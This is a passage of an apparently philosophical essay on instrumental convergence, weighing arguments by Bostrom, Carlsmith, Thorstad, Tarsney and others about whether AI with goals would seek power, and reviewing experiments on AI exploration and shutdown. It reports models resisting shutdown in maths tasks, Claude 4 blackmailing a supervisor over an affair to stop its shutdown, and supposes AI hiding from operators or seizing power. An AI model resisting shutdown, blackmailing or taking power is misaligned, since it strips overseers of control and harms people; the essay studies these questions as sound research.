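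Two assumptions make this conclusion easier to reach. The first is that extra resources never do harm, so the agent doesn't have to store, guard or think about them. The second is that what happens in a region depends only on its own state and what the agent does there, so the people of the next valley can't come over and break the gardener's fence. If they could, he would have to weigh that risk before taking their water.

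### Must an agent protect its goals?

An agent can threaten its own project, because it may stop wanting what it wants now. Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to guard against this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She knows this and doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, but not on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has.

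A critic on the forum LessWrong replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one without pressing it. It doesn't matter that she won't mind when the wall stays unpainted, since she is irrational for neglecting the means, not for failing to reach the goal.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal. They argue that as long as the agent has the goal, it can't have failed by giving it up, and once it has given it up, the goal is no longer its own to fail at.

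The principle about means gives them some support, because an agent can comply with it by dropping the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the objection that the ways of complying aren't equally rational. Giving up the belief that the means is necessary, for instance, seems less rational than taking the means or dropping the end. One could say the same about dropping an end for no reason, but that would require a separate principle about when to keep ends.

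Other critics think the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. An agent could score how good a future state *s* at time *t* is by the standards it has now, *V*₀(*s*ₜ), or by the standards it will have then, *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ). If Marian uses her present standards, an unpainted wall on the second day counts as a loss even though she won't mind it then, so she will press the button. An agent that used its future standards would have a strange incentive to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

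The critics seem right that an agent of the first kind has a reason to protect its goals. Gallow's agent is of this kind, because it uses its current desires to judge the outcome of changing them. But such an agent has this reason because it cares about what happens after it loses the goal, and someone could have a goal without caring about that. For example, a child who wants to finish a jigsaw puzzle may not mind if she loses interest tomorrow.

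In the discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that the AI systems people build may well judge the future by their present goals. Southan disputes only the claim that any rational agent must judge the future that way. Many agents have a reason to protect their goals, but the principle about means, on which the argument from having ends relies, doesn't show that every agent is irrational if it gives one up.

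People may also have reasons independent of this dispute to stick to their goals. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that stable goals help people use limited mental resources efficiently, avoid interference and stay motivated when no reward is in sight. An agent with unlimited attention and no trouble motivating itself would benefit much less from being stubborn.

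### Other ways to cope with danger

Even when a project is long and dangerous, making one's surroundings safer is only one way to improve the chance of finishing it. In the example with a 1% risk at each step, ten steps of protective work raised the chance of finishing a 100-step project from 0.37 to 0.82, but an agent could do about as well in several other ways.

The agent could instead finish sooner. If it found a way to complete the project in 20 steps, its chance of success would also be about 0.82, without any protection. This isn't possible for every project, since a gardener whose plants need ten years can't speed them up. But a builder can often put the roof on before winter and avoid having to protect the walls from snow.

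An agent could also learn to recover from disasters. Suppose the gardener keeps seeds and cuttings indoors, so that he can recover from nine out of ten disasters that would otherwise have destroyed the garden. The risk of ruin at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, just as it did with protective work, though frosts and fungus are as common as before. He needs to know a good deal about plants to do this. Knowledge and security are therefore partly substitutes. A gardener who can handle many kinds of trouble can manage in less stable surroundings, while one in very stable surroundings can get by on watering every evening without knowing why it works.

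A third possibility is slack, which means having more time, money or equipment than the plan would need if everything went well. Suppose the gardener only wants *some* garden of this kind to survive and can plant several in different places. If each has a 0.37 chance of surviving and they fail independently, the probability that at least one survives is about 0.60 with two gardens and 0.84 with four. So four unprotected gardens give him a slightly better chance than one protected garden. This isn't true if a single drought would kill all four, and the extra gardens don't help him if he cares about this particular garden because his grandmother planted it.

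He could also leave protection to other people, as the gardener leaves the walls and the reservoir to the estate's owner. Most people rely on others for nearly all their security. They call the fire brigade instead of keeping a fire engine, and they insure their houses instead of saving enough to rebuild them. Sharing these costs is usually much cheaper, since few houses catch fire in any one year. But an insurer can only pay for what money can replace, and a person who relies on others has to consider whether they will still be around and willing to help when something goes wrong.

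Hobbes's own solution was to make people's surroundings safer. He argued that people should submit to a common authority strong enough to protect them from one another, rather than go on gathering power until they died. Under such an authority, a farmer can keep his field without an army, so he has much less reason to seek more power. In return, he must obey the authority and pay taxes. The authority itself could also harm him, and many of Hobbes's critics have thought this a worse danger than the neighbours.

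The best response to a danger depends on the project and on what is likely to go wrong. A person about to cross a desert can't do much about the weather or the distance, so she takes extra water. Someone who has to give a speech outdoors tomorrow can move it indoors. If the danger is large enough, the vulnerability of plans is a reason to do something about it, but it is a reason to control one's surroundings only if that is better than the alternatives.

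### When protection provokes an attack

An agent can make itself less safe by trying to become safer if the danger comes from other agents, because they may respond to what it does. Hobbes thought that mutual fear was one of the main causes of war. Where there is no common authority, he argued, people who fear one another have a reason to strike first, even if none of them wants anything the others have. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a related problem. Each state arms because it fears the others, and this makes the others more afraid, so they arm as well.

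Suppose there is a 2% chance that people from the next village will raid the garden this year, and that a raid would destroy it unless stopped. Armed guards would drive off half of all raids, cutting the risk of losing the garden to 1% if the villagers didn't react to them. But the villagers can't tell whether the guards are there to defend the garden or to seize their fields, so they may attack while they still can. If the chance of a raid rises to 5%, the risk of losing the garden rises to 2.5%, which is higher than it was without guards. Guards who stop half of all raids make the garden safer only if their presence less than doubles the chance of a raid.

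This is most likely to happen when the same tools work for both defence and attack, when striking first is an advantage, or when protecting oneself takes something that others need. A locked door is safer in this respect than a private army, because nobody can use a locked door to invade a neighbour. Agents can also reduce the danger by letting others see what they are doing, or by accepting limits that both sides can check.

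An AI system could be in a similar position with the people who run it. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. But if operators watch for resistance and shut down any system that shows it, resisting may be a poor way for a system to keep running. One critic of the timing problem notes that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips might even change that goal, if people would turn the agent off when they discovered it.

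Such considerations restrain an agent only if others can notice what it does and respond. Hobbes assumed that others can usually respond, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of friends. An agent that could act in secret, or was far stronger than everyone else, would have less to fear from provoking them. It would still need to be fairly sure of its advantage, because if it were wrong, it would have given them a reason to attack.

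The gardener has no such advantage over the villagers downstream. If he diverts the stream, his water is secure only as long as they tolerate it, and he may need to guard the dam every night in summer. A tank that collects rain from his own roof might supply less water, but the villagers would have no reason to break it.

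## Does a reason shared by almost all agents tell us what advanced AI will do?

A gardener who needs water could collect it from his own roof or take the villagers' stream. Many people who write about AI fear that very capable machines would do the equivalent of taking the stream, whatever their goals. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument for this fear into steps. In the report's argument, it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI systems that make plans, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to deploy. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and humanity will eventually lose all its power. That would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.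 Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

Instrumental convergence supports the middle of this argument. As Thorstad explains, people expect AI systems to seek power because power helps with so many goals, and they expect safe systems to be hard to build because it is hard to think of a useful goal that power wouldn't help with. But even if something would help almost any agent, it doesn't follow that advanced AI will seize resources and resist shutdown. One must also show that whatever helps an agent gives it a reason, that agents will act on this reason even when doing so greatly harms people, and that we can predict this of the systems people will actually build.

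### Reasons that any desire would explain

*Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (Schroeder, 2010) summarises a theory on which all reasons depend on what people want or care about. Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so if there will be dancing at a party, that is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. The theory has more trouble with reasons that everyone is supposed to have. If Katie needs help, most of us think that this is a reason for anyone to help her, including people who don't care about her.

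Constitutivists look for a desire that every agent must have. Schroeder suggests instead that some reasons don't depend on any particular desire, because any desire would explain them. *Humean agent-neutral reasons?* (Evers 2009) quotes a small example from Schroeder's book, in which Susan has a reason to go to the lounge because there is coffee there and she wants some. She also wants to talk philosophy, and philosophers gather round the coffee, so she would still have the reason if she stopped wanting coffee. Schroeder's more ambitious example is Mary, who wants new shoes. One false belief might lead her to another, and so on until she has trouble getting the shoes. So Mary has a reason to believe any given proposition only if it is true, and someone who wanted a sandwich would have the same reason.

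This is weaker than the claim that anyone with an end has a reason to seek knowledge. A reason to believe something only if it is true isn't a reason to find out whether it is true, because the bell-ringer can avoid being wrong about what her bell is made of by having no opinion about it.

The example also relies on a very weak standard for what counts as promoting a desire. Schroeder says that someone who wants to get home on time has a reason to do anything that has "some chance" of getting her there. McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder’s Hypotheticalism*, objects that almost any action has some chance of doing that, even running the other way. False beliefs can also help. Suppose your keys are in the kitchen, but you wrongly think that Amy has them and that she is in the kitchen. You will go there and find your keys. If you still thought Amy had them but knew she was far away, you might not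 look there. McPherson concludes that the theory comes close to giving everyone a reason to do everything. In this sense, an AI might have a reason to resist shutdown, but it would also have a reason to shut itself down.

Evers considers a stricter definition that Schroeder also gives, on which an action promotes a desire if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. But it isn't clear what doing nothing means. If it means sitting still, nobody could ever have a reason to sit still, since sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. If it means carrying on as before, nobody could have a reason to carry on. Whatever it means, many actions won't pass the test. Evers doubts, for example, that believing an obscure metaphysical truth would make Mary more likely to get her shoes. So the reasons that everyone was supposed to share are too easy to come by on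 the looser definition and hard to find on the stricter one.

Schroeder replies to the complaint about too many reasons by separating the existence of a reason from its weight. An odd reason seems less odd if it has almost no weight. He also denies that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire and how well the action promotes it, so a weak desire could explain a weighty moral reason. He thinks a reason's weight depends on further reasons to give it more or less weight, and that only further reasons shared by all deliberating agents count. Evers finds this hard to believe. If you are choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, the fact that you had chocolate yesterday can be an excellent reason to give more weight to your liking for vanilla, even though many people don't share that reason.

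In predicting what an agent will do, how strong a reason is matters more than whether the agent has it. We could accept that every possible agent has some reason to acquire resources and still have no idea whether a given agent would ever act on that reason.

McPherson also considers reasons shared by a smaller group, such as all humans, and thinks this does little to rescue Schroeder's account of morality. Narrowing the group is easier to justify when forecasting AI, since only the agents people might build matter to the forecast. But the forecast then depends on facts about those systems and no longer follows from their having desires alone.

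### Extreme, moderate or none

Bostrom's argument also relies on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the two accounts of promotion philosophers have developed supports Bostrom's conclusion, though he leaves open that another might. On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely. As with Mary's shoes, we have to ask what we are comparing the action with, and the answer can't always be doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it doesn't make the job more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to compare pairs of actions, so that doing nothing *rather than writing to the department* promotes Artie's goal.

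Some alarming claims become less alarming once we state which options are being compared. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. That is no reason to fear Brett unless those are likely to be his only options. Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an AI will rarely have to choose between these two. People could even make sure of this by giving every agent, human or artificial, enough income to get moderate resources easily.

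Sharadin doesn't think that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal, which would be more worrying than if acquiring *moderate* resources did. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by acquiring too much.

On a second account, an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to how the goal represents it. Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, and each grain she counts brings the world closer to that goal. Getting richer doesn't, unless wealth is part of the goal. But walking to the beach doesn't obviously do so either, and Sia surely has a reason to walk there. Sharadin notes that defenders of this account usually combine it with the one about probability, so it adds little difficulty for Bostrom.

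Philosophers still disagree about promotion. *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017), for example, defends the probability account against the objection that it gives implausible results when a desire is certain to be satisfied anyway. But Bostrom's defenders may not need to settle this. An agent that plans well compares all the options it can think of, so the defenders can just ask whether the agent's best dangerous option is better, by its own standards, than its best safe one.

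The gum is still a counterexample if we put the question this way. Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are harder to dismiss, because an agent with one could always use more resources. Sharadin replies, much as Gallow does about becoming a billionaire, that having a lot is different from *pursuing* a lot, which is difficult and can go wrong in ways that earning a moderate income can't. So an agent with an open-ended goal may still do better by seeking fewer resources.

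This is a good reply for agents like Sharadin, who would have to spend years getting rich. It is less reassuring about an agent that could get rich in an afternoon at little risk. Sharadin gives us good reason to reject the conclusion that an agent will be dangerous whatever it wants. But he accepts that some goals would be dangerous, and an agent with an open-ended goal and easy access to resources could still be.

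### How much it would have to want power

Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals, from Goal Pursuit, a claim about what agents are likely to pursue. He adds that the catastrophe Carlsmith describes requires a stronger claim than either, *Catastrophic* Goal Pursuit, on which a wide range of agents are likely to pursue some of these things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because they would fail and partly because most people don't find ruling the world attractive.

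One argument for the catastrophic claim is that AI systems will have goals that people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that such goals could be harmless. For example, an AI might care slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous in the relevant way, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing their power, or care so much about something else that it would accept this loss.

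AI researchers have given several reasons to expect AI systems to acquire goals their developers didn't intend. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an artificial agent for seeing few tomato plants that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

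Thorstad doesn't think such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones, because those systems were very simple and language models understand much more about what people want. He tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine tries to cure cancer as fast as possible by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and said its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

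This shows that a machine need not take an instruction as literally as Russell's does. But it is weak evidence about what a machine would do with real power, because a machine can understand why something is wrong without caring that it is. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to take power from people would be unlikely to tell us.

He makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will also gather resources at other agents' expense. "Power" in their sense is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want it for a goal such as saving the whales.

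The second objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same and not be tempted by them. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but if it is right, we can't learn much by counting states.

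I think he is right about the counting, but the example can also help his opponents. If all the differences an agent cares about, such as how many roses are growing, are outside Dreamland, then it has a reason to stay outside, and this reason doesn't depend on the theorem.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, he would prefer a crime under most rearrangements. It doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Similarly, if training gives AI systems roughly the right values, it doesn't follow from such rearrangements that they could easily have turned out badly. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about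 whether training does this, and neither the theorem nor this objection to it settles the question.

### An employee who could steal ten million dollars

Carlsmith has since said that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence. In a later essay, he says it is not enough that an AI has *some* incentive to seek power, and lists what else would have to be true before it "went rogue", meaning that it sought power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

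The AI's behaviour must come from plans it can carry through, and it has to consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about what happens over a period long enough for it to get power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power helpful but not have time to steal any. Finally, going rogue has to be the best option overall, given everything the AI cares about.

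He illustrates the last condition with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. If it works, she will have ten million dollars but will have to live abroad under another name. She has to consider how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to fail, and how happy she is with her present life. If *p* is her chance of success, she should steal only if

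*p* × (value of the money − dislike of what she must do) − (1 − *p*) × badness of failure > value of her present life.

Suppose she values the money at 40, her dislike of lying and stealing at 10, the badness of failure at 30 and her present life at 10. With an even chance of success, stealing is worth 0.5 × (40 − 10) − 0.5 × 30 = 0, which is less than her present life, so she should keep her job. With a 99% chance, stealing is worth 29.4, so she should steal. But if her dislike of lying and stealing were 35, she should keep her job even with a 99% chance. The same is true if her present life were worth 30 to her, which is a reason to pay people well and is similar to Sharadin's idea about income.

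Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why the classic arguments for AI risk rely so heavily on convergence. They usually assume a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI doesn't have to worry about failure, and if it dislikes lying, it can probably find a way to take over without doing so. Even a slight preference for having the world over its best alternative would then be enough reason to take over. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that an AI could get into this position, but he thinks people should try to prevent it and may well succeed.

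This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would have to want power desperately, because even a mild preference is enough if power is very easy to get. But it is only a partial answer to Thorstad, who wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent can object to the result of a takeover as well as to the method. If it hates people losing control of their future, no method of takeover avoids this, and it will value the power less to begin with. So even when takeover is easy, we need to know whether AI systems will care about people's control over their lives.

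### Predicting an agent whose goals we don't know

Tarsney asks how much we could predict about an AI if we knew only that it had goals. In the model, an agent maximises expected utility, and a random process gives each possible outcome a utility. The process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no combination of utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

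He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A goal is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between any two options is at least as likely to take the one that serves the goal better as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to take that option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is practically certain to take it.

Suppose one shop sells only roses, and another sells roses and tulips. If agents care only about which flower they get, half of random agents will prefer tulips and go to the second shop. The other half will prefer roses and choose a shop at random, so the second shop gets about three quarters of the customers. In this sense, having a larger set of options is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

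Now suppose that two shops sell roses, tulips and lilies, and both often make mistakes. The first gives customers the flower they ask for 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. For the second, the figures are 90% and 5%. The second shop is better for any agent that isn't indifferent between all three flowers. Power of this kind, which makes an agent more likely to get whichever outcome it chooses, is absolutely convergent.

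Tarsney applies this to survival and knowledge. With some idealisation, an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so surviving doesn't take away any options and usually adds some. Free information can't take away options either, since the agent can always ignore it, as in Good's theorem. An agent will also accept at least a small risk to get an option that gives it more power in every direction. But real choices usually expand some of an agent's options and reduce others, and then these results don't apply.

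Tarsney proves that no definition of power can solve this problem completely. Suppose a plot of land could become a rose garden, a vegetable patch, a lawn or a car park, and an agent can have one of two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A push lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

An agent that would be equally happy with anything except a car park should take the veto, which rules out the car park, whereas the push leaves a one in six chance of it. An agent that cares only about roses should take the push, which raises its chance of getting them from one in three to one in two. Most of the agents we might meet will take the veto if most are easy to please, and the push if most are hard to please, so we can't say which power a random agent is more likely to choose until we know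 something about where its goals come from. Tarsney concludes that any ranking of all options by power must sometimes fail to predict what random agents choose.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a chance of *absolute* power, meaning that it could be certain of bringing about any outcome it liked. The easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent both want this, since the first could make sure there was no car park and the second that there were roses. Nobody will ever have quite this much power, but Tarsney shows that nearly as much would be nearly as attractive. An agent might give up a lot or take large risks to get such power, unless it expected to do very well without it.

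Convergence is most informative about the kind of AI that Carlsmith says people should avoid creating. In a world more like the present one, even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power, and trying to get it is dangerous and rules out things like a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks convergence might be relatively uninformative in such a world. He also stresses that he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

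Alexander Turner, who helped prove the theorem about options, has since argued that we can't predict dangerous behaviour without assumptions about how an AI selects its plans. Suppose the garden has a 95% chance of surviving if the gardener diverts the stream and a 90% chance if he collects rain from his roof. These chances depend on the stream and the weather, so we can't infer from them whether he will accept the lower one to spare the villagers. He won't if he cares only about success, but he may if he also cares about the villagers.

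Some people argue that the danger lies in the plans themselves, because most plans for achieving an extraordinarily ambitious goal would harm people. Turner replies that "most" depends on how we weight the plans, and that an AI averse to lying would choose a different plan than an AI that hates people.

The number of dangerous plans still matters. If 999 out of 1,000 plans that work are dangerous, an AI that takes the first working plan it finds will probably do harm. An AI that checks each plan for harm and keeps looking could find the safe one, but this might take much longer, and its owners might get impatient. Turner has come to agree with a critic that studying perfect choices was misguided. He now thinks the theorems are more relevant to the goals an AI uses in its own planning than to the rewards its developers give it.

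### How much is enough?

None of these arguments shows that an agent needs unlimited knowledge or protection, and for most goals, getting more will at some point stop being worth the effort.

Suppose the gardener has one water tank and an 8% chance of losing the garden to drought. Each further tank halves that risk, but building it adds a 1% chance that the garden dies of neglect. The second tank cuts the risk of drought from 8% to 4%, and the third cuts it from 4% to 2%. A fourth would cut it by one percentage point, but building it would add the same amount of risk, so he may as well stop at three. If he got better at building and each tank added only a 0.1% risk of neglect, he should have seven. If building added no risk, he would have no reason to stop, though the later tanks would hardly help. A gardener who was content with any risk of drought below 5% would stop at two.

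More capable agents may therefore want more protection than less capable ones with the same goal, because they can get it more easily. The difference is modest in this example, since making tanks ten times cheaper leads to only four more.

The gardener's reason to seek knowledge also has a limit, because learning more is useless once it wouldn't change what he does. If he can never be completely sure that the roses are healthy, how often he checks them will depend on how much trouble checking is.

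We can't tell how dangerous an agent is just from how much it wants, because a small amount of the wrong thing may be worse than a large amount of something else. The gardener can read every book about fungus without taking anything from the villagers, whereas Russell's imaginary machine wants to gain knowledge by experimenting on them. An AI that needed a lot of computing power to answer its questions might compete with people for electricity, even if it had no interest in controlling anyone.

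Protection doesn't always require power over people either. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them asked for something else, the others would go along with it. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

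Even then, an agent may only need the others to leave it alone, as the gardener does, and an agreement to share the water in dry years might be enough.

However, an AI might most want to prevent people from shutting it down or changing its goals, and its operators need to be able to do both if something goes wrong. An AI that made sure nobody could turn it off would take an important power away from people, even if it had no money and no wish to run anything. Sharadin's distinction between moderate and extreme resources doesn't help here, since even a moderate amount of this protection may be too much.

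### An AI that cares about people, or does as it is told

An AI might have other goals that affect how it protects itself. Suppose a machine looks after the garden and also cares about the villagers' safety. It will probably prefer the roof tank to the stream, since taking water from the stream could leave the villagers thirsty. If it uses the stream in a drought, it will try to leave enough for them to drink. It also has reason to learn things that a machine indifferent to the villagers might ignore, such as whether its weedkiller gets into their well.

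But it matters how the machine cares about safety. If it simply refuses to do anything that would hurt people, that rules out some ways of protecting the garden. If instead it wants people to be as safe as possible for as long as possible, it has a very ambitious goal and could use a great deal of power to achieve it. It might decide that the villagers would be safer without ladders or alcohol, and that turning it off would endanger them. Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility, in which an AI interprets "harmlessness" to include minimising harm even in the distant future, which nobody intended.

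Obedience also comes in different forms. Suppose the machine wants to follow its operators' instructions, whatever they are, more than it wants the garden to survive. If they tell it to shut down, it can do what it wants by shutting down. It would still have reason to protect itself from burglars who might give it false instructions, and to learn to recognise its operators' voices. So it would want knowledge and security, but mainly so that the right people could control it.

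By contrast, a machine that wanted to follow *as many* instructions as possible would have a reason to avoid being told to shut down, since it couldn't follow any more instructions after that. It might hide from its operators in the evening, when they usually turn it off, or encourage them to give it thousands of easy instructions.

Tarsney thinks that if we knew nothing about an agent, we should consider it as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. That seems right, but AI developers choose what to train their systems to do, and they can try to make a system averse to taking control from people. If they succeed, the system may leave its off switch alone even when protecting the switch would help it get everything else it wants.

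## Do present AI systems seek knowledge and security unasked?

Most AI agents now in use run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, much of it written by people, and then to follow instructions and finish tasks. With access to tools, a model can run programs, search files and send messages. Researchers have tested whether such agents look for information and whether they resist being turned off. The results are easy to misread, because several things can make an agent appear to seek security.

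Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a garden, and the agent disables a timer that would switch it off at night. If it did this to keep the plants alive, it should behave similarly when it has other jobs that a shutdown would interrupt, such as translating a book. It should also leave the timer alone when staying on doesn't help the garden, for instance because a second machine takes over at night. The behavior is unasked only if nobody told the agent to disable timers or rewarded it in training for doing so.

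But the agent might be imitating what it has read, since people have written many stories in which machines fight to survive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained fairly small models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, and found that such text contributes to bad behaviour. If the agent is imitating, its behaviour should depend more on whether the threat is dramatic than on whether survival is useful for its goal.

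The instructions might also be ambiguous. Someone who says "water the plants every night" and "the timer will turn you off at ten" hasn't explained which matters more, and clearer wording should solve the problem. Or the agent may habitually push past obstacles because its training rewarded finishing tasks. This explanation is the hardest to rule out, since the habit would also show up in many different jobs. The best test is whether the agent still resists when someone else would finish the job just as well.

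### Looking for information

An automatic drive to learn should be easy to see in tasks where exploring carries no penalty and brings large rewards. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed three such tasks in *Failing to Explore*. In one, a hidden curve has one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. The model can ask for the curve's height at up to 48 points, and its score is the greatest height it finds. It gains nothing by leaving questions unused, so it has every reason to search widely.

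A simple program that spread most of its questions over the whole range, then asked the rest near the best point found so far, reached 97% of the maximum score. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to do very little reasoning before answering, averaged 72%. Across the three tasks, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 93% of what the simple programs did. In one failed run, a smaller model explored with six questions and used the other 42 near low peaks.

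The models improved when JafariRaviz and colleagues split the same number of questions between separate attempts and kept the best result. In a tree-search task, GPT-5 rose from 63% of the maximum to 94% with four attempts of 12 questions each. A good explorer would gain nothing from this, because it could ask the same questions in a single attempt. GPT-5 improved because each new attempt gave it another chance to start on a good branch.

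Agents also settle too early on whom to trust. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to hand each of 50 jobs to one of two other agents, one of which was better. It usually committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many runs that was the worse one. A standard method for balancing exploration and exploitation chose the better one most of the time while occasionally trying the other.

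Present AI systems aren't very good at asking questions either. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand and Pepe, 2025) used a version of Battleship in which a captain can either fire or ask a partner about the hidden ships. Compared with 42 human players, many models had trouble asking informative questions and choosing good shots. The paper's methods increased the expected information from the captain's questions by up to 0.227 bits, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

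Training may explain some of this. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out that developers usually train agents to complete a task in as few steps as possible, which discourages them from exploring. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained only to complete tasks behave in narrow, repetitive ways, which hurts their later performance. Its solution is to alternate ordinary training with sessions that reward the agent for discovering more of its surroundings.

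These results count against the idea that anything with a goal will automatically try to learn. The models in the curve task had a goal, and exploring would have served it with no downside, as in Good's theorem. So they had a reason to learn, but they explored too little.

The agents may still have aimed to learn and been bad at it. A chess beginner who overlooks a checkmate in two moves is still trying to win. Companies have released more capable models since these experiments, and better planners may explore more. But if developers train an agent to be curious by rewarding exploration separately, its curiosity will no longer be evidence that having ends leads to seeking knowledge.

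*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks, explored more and succeeded more often. If they explored because it helped them adapt, their exploration would be closer to an instrumental aim than to curiosity rewarded for its own sake.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

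Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran the best-known shutdown experiments, first reported in 2025. As Thorstad describes them, thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and his co-authors counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

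Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was told to shut down even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told to prioritize shutdown over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the original instructions were ambiguous. They told three models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply, and all three complied every time. The models also complied when the instructions added that a newer model would replace them. Even without the clearer instructions, the models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had handed in their answers.

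This is good evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, but weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. If someone tried to drag the bell-ringer away, she would hold on to the rope until the bell rang and then go quietly. An agent that resists shutdown only while it has work to do behaves the same way. Telling it that shutdown matters more than the work changes what it is trying to do, so we should expect its means to change too.

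A habit of finishing tasks would also produce these results. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could let another model finish the maths problems after the shutdown. An agent that only wanted the problems solved would then have no reason to resist, while an agent with the habit might resist anyway.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, models with no explicit goal learned that their replacement would share their goals, and most still resorted to blackmail. Protecting themselves apparently no longer served those goals, so this looks less like instrumental reasoning and more like imitation or a separate wish to survive. But some of the models said they doubted that the replacement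 really shared their goals, so they might still have thought they were protecting those goals.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and one other study and rates self-preservation as "weakly plausible". It notes that a model in the blackmail scenario could protect its goal only by acting harmfully, so it may have treated the situation as a problem to solve. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario.

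### Different jobs, different reasons

To find out whether the behaviour is general, researchers need to vary the goals. Yufei He and colleagues did this in 2025 with InstrumentalEval, a test of 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted actions. A second model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

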